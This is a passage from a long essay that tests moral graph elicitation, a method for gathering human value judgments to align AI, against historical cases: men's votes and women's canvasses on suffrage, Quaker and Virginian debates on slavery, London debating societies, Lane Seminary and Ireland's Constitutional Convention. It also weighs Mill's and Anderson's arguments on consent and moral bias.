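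The Swiss men who voted in 1971 also knew more about the consequences of letting women vote. Le News' *Swiss women granted right to vote 50 years ago* (2021) lists nine cantons that had let women vote in cantonal elections by 1971, starting with Vaud in 1959. Many men had therefore seen women vote near home before deciding whether they should vote nationally. Raters who judge a cause from a story don't have that experience.

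Some cantons voted against the national majority in 1971. Support in Uri and the two Appenzells ranged from 29% to 40%. Women in Appenzell Innerrhoden could vote in federal elections after that year, but the canton excluded them from its own elections until the Federal Supreme Court ordered it to admit them. *On this day in 1971* (nadja.co, 2024) dates the order to 1990, and women first voted in the canton's elections in 1991. A sample of men from the whole country would have supported women's suffrage two decades before the court forced Appenzell Innerrhoden to accept it.

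### Two years in New York

The date of a survey can matter as much as the place. New York's men rejected women's suffrage by about 195,000 votes in November 1915, then approved it by about 102,000 in November 1917. About 1.30 million voted each time. If they were mostly the same men, a net one in nine switched from no to yes.

Carrie Chapman Catt, a leader of the suffrage campaign, estimated that campaigners had spoken directly to 60% of New York City's voters before the 1915 vote, according to Daily Suffragist's *Losing New York, 1915*. All five boroughs still voted no, and the New York Public Library notes that only four of the city's assembly districts were in favour. Two years later the city approved the measure by 103,863 votes, which outweighed a 1,570-vote defeat in the rest of the state. These figures come from a bookseller's note on the site of ABAA, an American antiquarian booksellers'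 association. The note adds that the suffragists raised more than $400,000 for the second campaign.

The arguments for women's suffrage were much the same in 1917 as in 1915, but the United States had entered the First World War in between. A suffrage poster in New York Heritage's *Winning the Vote in New York State* appealed to voters by saying that women were giving their work, their men and if necessary their lives. A man who voted yes in response may have felt he owed it to women. Daily Suffragist also mentions that in 1915 the question shared the ballot with an unpopular measure about a constitutional convention, though it blames the defeat mainly on most men not wanting women to vote.

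Support for women's suffrage sometimes fell from one vote to the next. In 1912 Michigan's men came within 760 votes of approving it, with 49.9% in favour. A year later support was 38.9%. Yes votes had fallen by about 79,000 while no votes had risen by only 17,000, so many supporters had probably stayed at home. In Oregon, support fell from 48% in 1900 to 39% in 1908, then rose to 52% in 1912. Some of New York's change may likewise have come from turnout and other events that year, rather than from voters changing their minds.

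If a moral graph had drawn its raters from such a crowd, the date would have changed the odds of a majority for women's suffrage but not guaranteed either result. Suppose that men rated wisdom exactly as they voted, and that about 15 of them judged each arrow in the graph, as in the 2023 trial. Fifteen New York men chosen at random would have produced a majority for suffrage about 28% of the time in 1915 and 62% of the time in 1917.

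### Massachusetts lets women answer

All these votes excluded women. Massachusetts came closest to showing what difference women would have made. In 1895 its legislature put a narrow question to an advisory public vote: "Is it expedient that municipal suffrage be granted to women?" Anyone who could vote for school committees could take part, including women, who had had that right since 1879.

Men voted against by 186,976 to 86,970, or slightly more than two to one. Women voted in favour by 22,204 to 861, which is 96%. But at least 575,000 women could have registered and voted, and only about 4% of them did.

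The 96% is a poor estimate of what women in general thought, because opponents had good reason to stay away. A woman who wanted to vote against women voting first had to register as a voter (Acton Historical Society, *Acton Women's 1895 Vote*, 2016). Anti-suffrage leaders also told women not to take part. They declared beforehand that women's silence would mean "opposition or indifference" (quoted in National Park Service, *Anti-Suffrage in Massachusetts*), which let them count every woman who stayed at home as being on their side.

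The absentees may have had other reasons for not voting. Some suffragists wanted a boycott because they thought a non-binding vote would achieve nothing useful. Registering also took some courage. In the small town of Acton, 21 women registered and 20 voted, and a local newspaper called the five from one village "brave ladies". In nearby Concord, some women reportedly registered only to vote no. If nothing else were known about the absentees, the true share of women in favour could be anything from 4% to more than 99%.

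The wording further limits what the result shows. "Expedient" makes the question about whether a change would be useful at the time, and "municipal" restricts it to local elections. Someone could believe that women had a right to vote in all elections and still think it inexpedient to begin with town councils.

Both sides kept using women's silence as evidence. Bernbaum, who opposed suffrage, argued that even by the suffragists' own claims, they represented only 5% to 10% of the state's women, and he counted all the others as not believing in suffrage. The same book gives the membership of the women's anti-suffrage association as 36,761, about 6% of the women who could have voted in 1895. By Bernbaum's reasoning, the other 94% did not believe in opposing suffrage. The National Park Service says suffragists outnumbered the women who campaigned against suffrage.

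Still, the suffragists do not seem to have been confident of a majority. Bernbaum reports that they worked against a 1913 bill that would have let Massachusetts women vote yes or no on suffrage, because they knew how few supporters an official count would find. He opposed suffrage, so his account of their motives needs some caution. But Blackwell, a suffragist, made a similar admission in *Women Do Not Want It* (1912), where she wrote of "the indifference of most women and the opposition of a few".

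### The postcards of 1910

In Britain, the Women's National Anti-Suffrage League opposed giving women the vote in parliamentary elections but supported their voting in local ones. Its monthly paper, The Anti-Suffrage Review (1910), lists the Countess of Jersey as chairman and the novelist Mrs Humphry Ward as a member of the executive committee. In 1910 the League tried to count women's opinions by sending postcards to those who could already vote in local elections. According to The Spectator (1910), the postcards asked whether or not they wanted the parliamentary vote.

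Early in November, Ward announced results from Southampton, Westminster, Central Finsbury and Croydon. The Spectator reported majorities against ranging from about three to one to nine to one. The fuller count was 9,845 against and 2,520 in favour, or almost four to one, but it left out many of the women the League had approached. A week later, a letter in The Spectator added that 2,763 had given neutral replies and 5,808 no indication. Of all these women, about 47% were against and 12% in favour.

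The letter also objected to how the League had gathered the answers. In Bristol and North Berkshire, its canvassers had asked women in person instead of by postcard, which the writer thought tended to favour whoever was asking, especially among the poor. The suffragist Lady Chance made the stronger objection that she could cite another canvass of women with exactly the opposite result. If campaigners on both sides could find large majorities among similar women, the person asking probably influenced the answers a good deal.

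Another weakness is that the League's postcard asked women whether they desired the vote, rather than whether women should be able to vote. A woman might not want to vote herself and still see no reason to keep the vote from her neighbour. A wisdom rating is meant to avoid measuring this kind of personal preference.

As with the slave trade, petitions are a poor guide to what the majority thought, though they show that both sides had many committed supporters. In 1929, 170,397 women and 78,840 men signed a Swiss petition for women's suffrage, according to Swiss Parliament's *Women suffrage*. If a third of the country's roughly four million people were adult women, about one woman in eight signed. The British League collected 337,018 signatures against women's suffrage.

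### Would women have changed the result?

In Massachusetts, counting the women who voted raised support from 32% to 37%. That rise is too small to judge by, because women cast fewer than one vote in twelve, whereas a representative sample would have been about half women. With men at 32%, at least 68% of women would have had to favour the change for it to win a majority. That many may have, but neither the turnout nor Blackwell's admission suggests it.

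If American women had answered as the British postcard respondents did, including them would have lowered the share in favour. Only about a fifth of the British women who took a side supported votes for women, a smaller share than among male voters in nearly every American referendum. The canvass is too unreliable to show that women were more opposed than men, but it makes it unsafe to assume that including an excluded group will always help that group's cause. Enslaved people, by contrast, were far more clearly opposed to slavery than the free people around them.

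Some women opposed suffrage for their own reasons rather than in deference to men. The National Park Service describes well-off women who thought they had more influence through charities and their families than they would have through the ballot. Some feared the votes of immigrant and working-class women. Boston newspapers reported an African American anti-suffrage organisation in 1913, and some Black women objected because they expected the vote to exclude them anyway. A rater who expected to be excluded might have recognised equal voting as wiser while opposing the measure on offer.

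Women's turnout after they gained the vote does not show whether they had wanted it. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, and about two-thirds of all adult women voted at the first election, so women could turn out in large numbers when their votes counted. But one former anti-suffragist who voted in Massachusetts in 1920 said that she still had not believed in suffrage and was simply doing her political duty. In the United States, women's turnout rate did not catch up with men's until 1980, according to the Pew Research Center.

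### Mill on consent

Even a perfect survey of women would have left a problem that the philosopher John Stuart Mill had described in *The Subjection of Women* (1869). He was answering the claim that men's authority over women differed from slavery because women accepted it willingly. He first replied that many did not. Women had protested in print, and thousands had petitioned Parliament for the vote.

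Mill argued that other women's silence was weak evidence of consent. He thought that people who live under a long-established power first complain about its abuse and only later about the power itself. Plenty of wives complained of cruel husbands, but a wife who did so usually had to go on living with the man she had accused, which discouraged even these complaints.

Mill then explains how women came to hold their opinions. A master who only wants work from a slave can rely on fear. Most men, he argued, wanted a wife's affection as well as her obedience, "not a forced slave but a willing one", so they needed to influence what she thought. Girls learned from their earliest years that a good woman submits to others and lives for them. A married woman also got her income, her social standing and most of her pleasures through her husband, which gave her a strong reason to become the kind of woman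 men liked.

Mill argued that what people called women's nature was largely the product of training, and he concluded that nobody yet knew what women would want under other conditions. If women would say they were content whether or not their position was good for them, their saying so is weak evidence that it was. A woman in 1870 who heard a story about a wife coming to want the vote might say the wife had become less wise, simply because she herself had learned to think of wisdom as deference.

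Bernbaum objected that when suffragists called indifferent women "unenlightened", people took it as an insult rather than an explanation. He argued that the average woman had heard the suffragists' case many times and would have said so if she had thought men were oppressing her. An analyst who accepts every yes and attributes every no to a bad upbringing will always find that women wanted the vote. Opponents could explain away support in the same way, as Bernbaum did when he blamed the spread of suffragist ideas on propaganda paid for mainly by a few rich women.

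The reply works against anyone who uses Mill's argument to count noes as yeses, because a reason to trust a no less is not evidence for a yes. But Mill can still defend treating the two answers differently. If girls' upbringing and wives' dependence both pushed women towards accepting the existing arrangement, a woman who asked for the vote was speaking against that pressure, and we learn more from her answer. Historians can investigate whether the pressure existed by looking at education, income and the law, without first deciding which answer was right.

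One way to test Mill's theory is to look at women who depended less on men. The women on the League's lists were householders, and many were widows or unmarried. Most of those who took a side still opposed votes for women. If the canvass was at all reliable, this is evidence against the simplest version of the theory, in which women repeated what their husbands wanted to hear. Mill could answer that they had all grown up with the same lessons. That may be true, but it makes it hard to name any woman in 1910 whose opposition he would have accepted, which was Bernbaum's complaint.

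Blackwell argued that suffrage should be judged on its merits, not by how many women wanted it. Earlier improvements in women's position now had everyone's approval, she said, but none would have happened if reformers had waited for most women to ask. Her argument does not depend on a theory about why women were indifferent, but accepting it means no longer letting the crowd decide.

Mill's conclusion did not depend on knowing what most women wanted. He argued that there was no need to forbid women from doing things they would not choose to do anyway, so the law could let each woman decide. Bernbaum disagreed, because he thought the right to vote brought a duty to use it. But Mill's argument is reasonable for a lawmaker, who can offer the vote without settling what every woman thinks of it. Someone building a moral graph still has to decide whether to count the women who said no, and their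 rule for doing so is trustworthy only if they chose it before seeing the answers.

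## Did people who reflected judge differently from the majority?

Votes, petitions and canvasses are at best evidence of what the majority thought. A wisdom rating is supposed to record what people endorse on reflection, so a defender of moral graphs can accept nearly everything this evidence shows about abolition and women's suffrage and still think the historical test measures the wrong thing.

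This reply works only if people who reflected judged differently from people who did not, and some did. In 1776 the Quakers of Pennsylvania and New Jersey decided to expel members who refused to free their slaves, and in 1834 students at an Ohio seminary decided within weeks to support immediate abolition. But the Quakers took 88 years to reach their decision, and Virginia's legislators debated slavery for two weeks in 1832 and kept it.

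### Three meanings of reflective endorsement

"Reflective endorsement" can mean what people accept after hearing arguments. It can also mean what they accept after living by a new value, as when a farmer frees his slaves, hires workers and after five years would not go back. Or it can mean what people would accept if they had all the relevant facts, unlimited time and no prejudice or self-interest.

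Moral graph elicitation defines "wiser" by what people find once they have learned to choose by a value. But the raters in the 2023 trial had only read short stories about people who had done so, so their answers are closer to quick responses to an argument. Evidence that experience or ideal reflection improves moral judgement therefore does not automatically support wisdom ratings.

### Eighty-eight years of Quaker meetings

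The Quakers, or Society of Friends, came closest to changing their minds about slavery through discussion alone. In Pennsylvania and New Jersey, monthly meetings passed difficult business up to quarterly meetings and then to a Yearly Meeting, which made the rules. They waited for what they called the sense of the meeting instead of voting. Soderlund (1985) describes this in *Quakers and Slavery* as general agreement that the members' judgement reflected God's will.

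In 1688 four men from Germantown, near Philadelphia, submitted a protest against slavery. According to Miami University's *1688 Germantown Protest* (2026), they represented a community of Dutch and German immigrants who were disturbed to find English Quakers holding Africans as slaves. *Protest, 1688*, by Mueller, quotes their two main arguments. They argued that the Golden Rule forbids carrying people off and selling them, since nobody would want to be treated that way. They also argued that people who think stealing is wrong should not buy what others have stolen. The Quarterly Meeting found the question "of too great a weight" to decide, and the Yearly Meeting declined to judge it because it concerned Quakers in so many other places. About half of the Quakers owned slaves at the time, according to Teaching American History's *Protest of the Germantown Mennonites Against Slavery*.

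The later steps were small. In 1696 the Yearly Meeting advised members not to encourage the import of slaves. Friends around Chester, in Pennsylvania, pressed for more in 1711, 1715, 1716 and 1729. Philadelphia Yearly Meeting's *Brief Statement of the Rise and Progress of the Testimony*, an official history from 1843, quotes the replies. In 1715 Chester's quarterly meeting agreed unanimously that Friends should stop importing slaves. In its reply, the Yearly Meeting also told everyone to "forbear judging or reflecting on one another" over keeping slaves. In 1716 the Yearly Meeting asked members to avoid buying newly imported slaves, so as not to offend those who objected, but added that "this is only caution and not censure".

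Importing slaves became an offence in 1719. From 1743 local meetings had to report regularly on whether their members were buying imported slaves, and in 1758 Friends began systematic visits to persuade the remaining slaveholders. TriCollege Libraries dates the end of Quaker slaveholding to 1774, while most accounts give 1776, probably because they count different rules. American Battlefield Trust's *Quakers Address the Problem of Slavery* explains that the Yearly Meeting banned buying and selling slaves in 1774 and told owners to free theirs as soon as they could. In 1776 the Meeting told local meetings to disown anyone who still refused.

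Much of this supports the defenders of moral graphs. Many Quakers had money at stake, nobody outside the Society forced them to act, and they argued about the same point as in the kind master's story. Soderlund reports that Quaker slaveholders said they treated their slaves well and never beat them. Their critics answered that Africans had been captured by force, and that slavery could not exist without at least the threat of violence. The Society eventually accepted the critics' conclusion.

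But a survey at almost any time before the 1750s would have missed it. The minute of 1716 treats the objectors as people with tender consciences who deserved some courtesy, but it does not call them wiser. Waiting for general agreement also gave slaveholders something close to a veto. A moral graph that drops an arrow whenever a substantial minority objects would have a similar effect. If asked on their own, Chester's Friends would have stopped buying imported slaves by 1716.

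The discussion was also far from free. In the 1730s most of the Friends who guided the Yearly Meeting were wealthy, and many owned slaves. Until 1753 the Quaker overseers of the press refused to approve any paper against slavery, and members could be disowned for publishing without approval. Friends in Rhode Island disowned John Farmer, a visiting English Quaker, when he would not keep quiet. In 1738 Benjamin Lay, who had already lost his membership in England, came to the Yearly Meeting wearing military dress under a plain coat and ran a sword through a hollow book containing a bladder of red juice, splashing the Friends nearby. The meeting announced that it was not responsible for him. John Woolman, who worked patiently within the Society, had much more success in the 1750s.

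Opponents of slavery had also taken control of the Yearly Meeting early in the 1750s, so some of the shift came from different people making the decisions. War unsettled the Society too. Friends Journal's *Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, 1758* (1958) notes that an outbreak of frontier fighting had led Quakers to give up control of Pennsylvania's government two years before the 1758 meeting.

It's not clear how many slaveholders the arguments persuaded. According to Friends Journal's *Inside the 339 Manumissions and Beyond Project*, many Quakers sold the people they held, only a few freed them, and some left their meetings rather than comply. TriCollege Libraries says many Quakers freed their slaves and some bought slaves from one another to free them, and Soderlund writes that Friends freed most of their slaves in the late 1770s. These accounts are compatible if many owners sold before the ban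 on selling and most of the others then freed the people they still held. In that case, the Society was more united in 1776 partly because those who disagreed had left, and the ban had sent many people to new owners even though it cleared the Society's conscience.

### What London audiences decided in 1788

In 1788 Londoners could pay to hear a debate about the slave trade and then vote on it. Commercial debating societies hired large rooms and advertised their questions in the newspapers. *London Debating Societies* (Andrew, 1994) gives audiences of 400 to 1,200 for the years after 1779. Hostile writers complained that the debates mixed lawyers and politicians with mechanics. Women attended and, at some societies, spoke. Most people in the room risked nothing by their vote, although a few may have had money in the trade.

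The results depended heavily on the question, as the advertisements in London Record Society's *London debates* (1994) show. In February the School of Eloquence asked whether justice, Christianity, policy or humanity could justify the slave trade. An African man described his own experience on the first evening, a woman spoke to great applause a week later, and the audience voted against the trade. Coachmakers' Hall asked instead whether abolishing the trade completely would be consistent with Britain's political and commercial interests. That debate took five evenings over a month. Most speakers seemed to favour abolition in the second week, but on 6 March the majority decided that total abolition would be inconsistent with those interests.

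The two audiences could have agreed, since someone can think a trade unjust and also expect its abolition to cost the country money. In September the audience at Coachmakers' Hall decided that an advocate of the slave trade could not be a real friend of Britain's constitutional liberties. A wisdom rating would have combined the questions of justice and economic cost. A Londoner who read about a merchant leaving the trade would have had to decide whether the merchant had given enough weight to his family's income and his country's commerce. The February and March votes suggest that the answer would have depended on which of the two questions the story raised.

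Wording seems to have mattered on other subjects too. In May a majority at Coachmakers' Hall agreed that it was disgraceful to deny Roman Catholics liberties that Methodists and others had. In November a meeting there decided against giving every Christian denomination equal civil liberty.

On 17 March the audience at La Belle Assemblée agreed that women's abilities entitled them to university honours, the vote and seats in Parliament, 130 years before any British woman could vote for an MP. The society had several ladies of distinction as patrons, let women speak in veils and charged half a crown for admission, five times the sixpence some other societies charged. The notice of the debate praised its wit and pleasantry, so some of the audience may not have been entirely serious. In December the audience at Coachmakers' Hall decided that women could not acquire as much wisdom and knowledge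 as men.

None of these votes shows that anyone changed their mind, because there is no record of what the audiences thought beforehand. Andrew adds that the results usually come from the societies' own advertisements the following week. Campaigners also used the halls to win support. *‘An Absurd Rage for Public Speaking’* (2024) describes a woman, known only as the "Fair Orator", who argued for abolition before hundreds of people in May 1789, on the eve of Parliament's first debate about ending the slave trade. An audience that came to hear her was probably more sympathetic to abolition than London as a whole.

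### Lane Seminary and the Virginia legislature

The students at Lane Seminary, a college for Protestant ministers in Cincinnati, are a clearer case of people changing their minds. Over eighteen evenings in February 1834, they discussed whether slaveholding states should abolish slavery immediately, and whether Christians should support the American Colonization Society, which wanted to send free Black Americans to Africa. Many had favoured colonisation beforehand, and some came from slaveholding families and could expect to inherit slaves.

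One of the speakers, James Bradley, had been taken from Africa as a small child and later bought his freedom. He answered the claim that freed people could not look after themselves by pointing out that enslaved people already looked after themselves and their masters. By the end, the students almost unanimously supported immediate abolition and had turned against colonisation.

The students also acted on what they had decided, setting up an anti-slavery society and teaching in schools for Black residents of the city. When the trustees banned the society that autumn, most of the students gave up their places at the college, which is better evidence of conviction than a show of hands. Many of them went to Oberlin College.

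Still, the two sides of the debate were not evenly matched. Theodore Weld, the student who organised it, was a gifted evangelist who had spent months winning over his classmates in private, and historians have compared the evenings to a revival meeting. The students were young, devout and living in a free state. If a skilful speaker can bring a group like that to near-unanimity in three weeks, we should be cautious about inferring from their agreement that the view is true. The agreement at Lane is more persuasive evidence than that at most revivals because the students heard from someone with direct knowledge of slavery.

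Virginia's House of Delegates heard no such testimony when it debated whether to end slavery. In August 1831 Nat Turner, an enslaved preacher, led a revolt in which the rebels killed more than fifty white people. That winter the delegates, all white men and many of them slaveholders, debated the question for about two weeks. Thomas Jefferson Randolph, a grandson of the former president, proposed a very gradual plan under which children born to enslaved women after a future date would eventually become free and leave the state.

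The House decided by a fairly narrow majority that it was not the time to act. Most delegates from the west of the state, where there were few slaves, wanted to act, while most from the east, where slaves were a large part of the wealth, did not. Even the critics of slavery talked a great deal about its danger and expense to white people. Afterwards the legislature restricted Black preachers and religious meetings, and Thomas Dew, a professor at the College of William & Mary, published an attack on the emancipation plans that became a standard defence of slavery.

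As with the votes in Parliament, a defender could say that a decision about a law is not a wisdom rating, and several delegates who voted against action did call slavery an evil. But the debate is still a problem for anyone who thinks hearing both sides is usually enough. The delegates had time, education and a strong reason to take the subject seriously, but where their constituents' property lay predicted their votes better than anything said in the chamber.

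### Ireland's Constitutional Convention

Modern citizens' assemblies allow a more direct comparison between people who deliberated and those who did not. In 2012 Ireland set up a Constitutional Convention of a hundred members, with a chair and about two citizens for every politician. A polling company recruited the citizens to resemble the electorate in age, sex, region and social class, while the political parties chose their own representatives. In April 2013 the members spent a weekend on same-sex marriage. They heard from lawyers, academics and campaigners on both sides, talked in small groups and voted by secret ballot. About 80% wanted the constitution to allow it, compared with about 62% of voters in the referendum of May 2015.

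Deliberation may have caused the gap of almost twenty percentage points, but other differences could also explain it. A third of the members were politicians, the citizens were people willing to give up their weekends, and two years and a hard-fought campaign separated the votes. Opinion polls had also shown majority support before the Convention met. Members therefore moved further in the direction opinion was already going, and most of them had nothing to lose from the change. We can't tell from their vote whether a weekend of discussion would have won them over to a cause with 5% support.

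The table compares what people stood to lose in each case.

| Case | Who took part | What they stood to lose | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quakers, 1688–1776 | Members in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, many of them slaveholders at first | Slaves, and membership for dissenters | 88 years | Disownment of members who refused to free their slaves |
| London societies, 1788 | Paying audiences of both sexes | Very little | One to five evenings | Against the trade as unjust; against total abolition as costly |
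| Lane Seminary, 1834 | Theology students, one of them formerly enslaved | For some, an inheritance; later, their places | Eighteen evenings | Near-unanimity for immediate abolition |
| Virginia, 1832 | White male legislators, many of them slaveholders | Slaves, and their constituents' support | About two weeks | No emancipation |
| Ireland, 2013 | Recruited citizens and politicians | Very little for most | One weekend | About four in five for same-sex marriage |

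Slaveholders took generations to change their position or refused to, as one would expect if self-interest distorts moral judgement. Five cases can't establish a rule, and the groups differed in many other ways. But a representative sample of free Virginians in 1832 would have looked far more like the legislature's constituents than like the students at Lane.

### Anderson on power and resistance

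The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has turned this suspicion about self-interest into a general account of moral error. In *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson*, a podcast interview from the Prindle Institute for Ethics, she starts from the idea that right and wrong depend on principles that everyone could accept. Nobody can work these out alone, because what other people can accept is partly a question of evidence. But the people with the time and authority to settle moral questions usually benefit from existing arrangements, and their conclusions tend to favour themselves.

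Slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that slaves were happier and better cared for than wage workers in the North, and Anderson thinks many of them believed it. In *Moral Bias and Corrective Practices* (2015), she argues that the standard methods of moral argument did not correct them. Abstract principles such as the Golden Rule did not settle the question, because both sides accepted them and disagreed about how they applied. In 1713, for example, the Quakers' London Yearly Meeting admitted that the slave trade violated the Golden Rule but still refused to forbid members to take part.

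Opponents of slavery had similar blind spots. Anderson's example is the French philosopher Condorcet, who held that both slavery and women's inequality violated people's rights. He wanted equal rights for women immediately but was prepared to leave most slaves in bondage for decades so that their owners would not be ruined.

In her view, resistance did more than argument to correct the bias. Enslaved people ran away, broke tools and published accounts of their lives, while their allies petitioned and boycotted sugar. These actions disrupted normal life and made it harder for the powerful to ignore criticism. The escapes were also evidence against the claim that slaves were better off than Northern workers, since people steadily fled slavery for the North and no comparable number of Northern workers went south asking to be enslaved. She compares such practices to blinding in a drug trial,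 which gives us more reason to trust the result but doesn't guarantee that it is true. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) similarly attributes Britain's two abolition acts to persistent activists and resistance by enslaved people.

If Anderson is right, moral graph elicitation omits the most important part, which is confrontation with people who can hold the rater to account. A rater reads a story alone and can reject its lesson without consequence. Adding enslaved people to the sample would help, but they would only be answering a multiple-choice question and could not confront the slaveholders whose answers offset theirs.

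Critics object that Anderson draws sweeping conclusions from very few cases. Her case studies came mostly from the United States, according to a project description by the ACLS (2013), an American funder of humanities research. She has since lectured on British abolition, as discussed in University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, and considered Haiti and Jamaica in *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014). This work answers the complaint about geography, but nearly all the evidence still concerns slavery, an institution whose victims were able to resist.

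Animals, young children and future generations can't organise a revolt, yet many countries have laws to protect them, so arguments made on their behalf must have persuaded someone. The political scientist Neta Crawford, in *Argument and Change in World Politics* (2002), says that ethical argument played a substantial part in ending slavery and colonial rule. Anderson could reply that groups unable to resist have usually waited longest for protection and received the least.

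Anderson's strongest statements also conflict with the historical cases. She says in the interview that when people just sit in a room and talk, nothing ever happens. The Quakers did largely that, and it worked, although it took them most of a century. Virginia had the most violent resistance of the five cases, and its legislators responded by tightening control. The rebels in Saint-Domingue destroyed slavery without having to convince their owners that it was wrong. So resistance can end a practice without correcting the judgement of those who benefited from it, which matters for a method that depends on people's judgements. The most defensible version of Anderson's view is that the powerful are unlikely to correct themselves reliably by argument alone, which fits both the Quaker and Virginian cases.

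### Living without slavery

The evidence about experience is also mixed. *Don’t Be An Asch-Hole*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, imagines bringing a white Southerner from the early 1800s to the present to live for a few years in a society without slavery. The post suggests that he would soon stop defending slavery, even if he learned few new facts, and asks whether he would have gained any insight or just adopted his new neighbours' views. One way to find out would be to send him home and see whether he became pro-slavery again, which would show that he had only been conforming.

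John Newton, the English clergyman who wrote "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships when he was already religious and felt no moral scruples about it. He gave up the sea in 1754 but did not publish his attack on the slave trade until 1788. The University of Bath's account connects his change of heart with the rise of the abolitionist movement, so more than thirty years away from the trade were apparently not enough by themselves to change his mind.

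White Southerners had to live without slavery after 1865, and many of them drew the opposite lesson from the one in the blog post. Southern legislatures tried to keep as much of the old system as they could by quickly passing the Black Codes, laws that restricted where freed people could work and punished those without a job. In Jamaica, sugar production fell after emancipation, and planters concluded that free labour had failed. Many freed people had left the plantations to farm their own land and would have judged the experiment very differently.

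Anderson addresses this in her 2014 lecture, arguing that trying out new ways of living is more likely to correct moral bias when everyone affected can help design the trial and interpret its results. This condition makes experience a more plausible guide, but it means that Jamaican planters and Southern legislators no longer count as a fair test of it. It also makes it essential to include formerly enslaved people, who had known both slavery and freedom and could compare them, as Bradley did at Lane.

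### Judgement under ideal conditions

A defender can set aside all these cases by saying that nobody in them reflected well enough. The Virginians were frightened and self-interested, and the Londoners had only a few evenings to reflect. On this view, only what they would have accepted under ideal conditions matters.

John Rawls described one version of the ideal in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with the moral judgements they are most confident of, made calmly and without a personal stake, and looks for principles that explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, the person revises whichever seems less secure, and continues until their principles and judgements fit together. They consider the main rival theories before settling. Rawls called the end state reflective equilibrium and left open whether everyone would reach the same one.

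In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a more ambitious version, called coherent extrapolated volition, as a goal for a very powerful AI. The AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would act only where those extrapolated wishes agreed.

Our belief that slavery was wrong makes it easier to assume that a slaveholder who knew everything about his slaves' lives, and had no money at stake, would have freed them. We describe these ideal conditions with that belief in mind. Anderson argues that reflective equilibrium did not clearly favour the abolitionists, since they shared many authoritarian, Biblical and racist assumptions with the defenders of slavery. A planter who reflected would have started from his existing beliefs about Scripture, order and race, and could have made them fit together quite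 well.

People today also reach different conclusions when they sincerely try to set aside the opinions around them. In the Slate Star Codex post, the writer imagines waking in a society where everyone finds abortion horrifying, and thinks he would still defend it. The first commenter had tried much the same exercise and abandoned his support for abortion rights.

No survey can measure what a crowd would endorse under ideal conditions, so historical counterexamples cannot refute claims about it, and those claims cannot show that any particular set of ratings is right. Even if a crowd in 1780 would have endorsed emancipation under ideal conditions, it might have told a researcher something else. The claim that wisdom ratings approximate ideal reflection can still be partly tested. If it is true, ratings should move in a consistent direction as raters get more time, better information and testimony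 from the people affected, and they should depend less on who wrote the story. Researchers could give some raters a few minutes with a story and others several days of discussion, then compare the arrows that each group draws.

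## What would a moral graph have made of these causes?

No one has published a run of moral graph elicitation on a past crowd. The closest substitute is to follow its rules by hand, as the reconstruction below does for the story of the kind master. The rules are the designers' own, but the cards and the raters' answers are invented, so the results show only what the procedure would do if those assumptions were right.

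On those assumptions, the interview would replace "abolish slavery" with a personal value about respecting other people's liberty. Free raters would rank that value below treating slaves kindly. If most of the raters were enslaved, the liberty value would rank first under one of the two published rules for drawing arrows but not under the other.

### What the interview does to a slogan

Klingefjord and colleagues call a statement ideological if it "aims at justifying one social order or political arrangement over another", and give "Defund the Police" as one example. "Abolish slavery" and "votes for women" fit the definition just as well, because each demands a change in who may own or govern whom. Both were also collective goals. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's August 2023 post, the designers built the interview to filter out such goals.

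The chatbot would therefore record neither cause. An abolitionist might end up with a card called "respect for another's liberty", under which a chatbot would look for signs that someone stays only because he is forced to, and for chances to let him decide where he lives and works. A suffragist might end up with a card about taking a woman's own judgement of her interests seriously. Both would probably recognise themselves in these cards. But neither card includes a demand for a new law, and a slaveholder could apply the first to one trusted servant while keeping everyone else he owned enslaved.

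The other side would lose its slogans too, including "white supremacy", the designers' own example, but it would lose less. Kind mastery would pass through the interview almost unchanged, with ownership taken for granted, because it describes how a master behaves under the existing law and is not a slogan. People who object to an arrangement have to name it, which people content with it can avoid by talking about how to behave within it.

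The designers can reply that the graph keeps whatever was good in the slogan. Klingefjord and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks hierarchical organisations are wrong because she values hearing out people with little power. The graph would keep that value without her ideology. Edelman and colleagues say that "Abolish the Police" may only signal loyalty to a group, or may be shorthand for a complex position on public safety and spending. For many abolitionists, "abolish slavery" was shorthand for an argument that no amount of kindness makes it acceptable to own someone. That argument is about an institution, and it has no obvious place in a list of things to notice when making a choice.

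The interview could be hardest on enslaved participants. A woman who says she wants to be free has stated a goal, and one that is plainly in her own interest. The August 2023 post says that the designers framed a later screen, where participants pick out wise values, to discourage choices that serve the participant or the participant's group. Keeping her enslaved serves her master just as much, but that doesn't appear on his card about kindness. The post also raises the concern that people with more education or better English might end up with better cards. This could put enslaved participants at a disadvantage, because several Southern states had laws against teaching them to read.

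Another risk comes when the software merges duplicate cards. It ignores their titles and treats two cards as the same value if people following them would pay attention to exactly the same things. A Quaker who freed his slaves out of compassion and a master who fed his slaves well out of compassion might both have listed signs of suffering and chances to relieve it. The software could then merge their cards, and nobody would rate the difference between freeing slaves and feeding them well.

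### Who writes the story

Suppose kindness and liberty remain as separate cards. Raters will compare them only if the language model proposes the pair. If the model treats them as different goods, it writes no story about them, and the graph can't contain an arrow between them.

If the model does write a story, its answers to the three questions will depend on the morals it has learned. A modern model might write that both values were really about the wellbeing of the people who worked for the master. In its story, he comes to see that nobody who can be sold is well, so the freedom to leave matters more than food and rest. A model with the opinions of a Virginia planter could start from the same concern and reach the opposite conclusion. In its version, a man who freed his slaves learns that they have no land, no employer and nobody to protect them, and decides that he should have kept them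 and looked after them.

The designers know about this problem. In its October 2023 report on the trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute considers letting a far more capable AI extend the graph, but only if it can't produce moral reasoning that "sounds good" for arbitrary changes of value. But the planter's version already sounds reasonable enough, and defenders of slavery published very similar arguments.

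Raters may also give the source of a judgement too much credit. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment in which people read ChatGPT's advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. The advice influenced their judgements with or without an argument. A story about growing wiser isn't quite advice, but it has an obvious moral, which an unsure rater may simply accept.

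Careful wording would help a little. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a study that uses historically limited AI models, used survey questions that contained no explicit moral vocabulary and that readers in 1930 and today would both understand. It replaced a reference to "the birth control movement" with a description of the practice itself. A story for a past crowd could follow similar rules, but it would still have to say what the person in it had learned, which can't be done neutrally.

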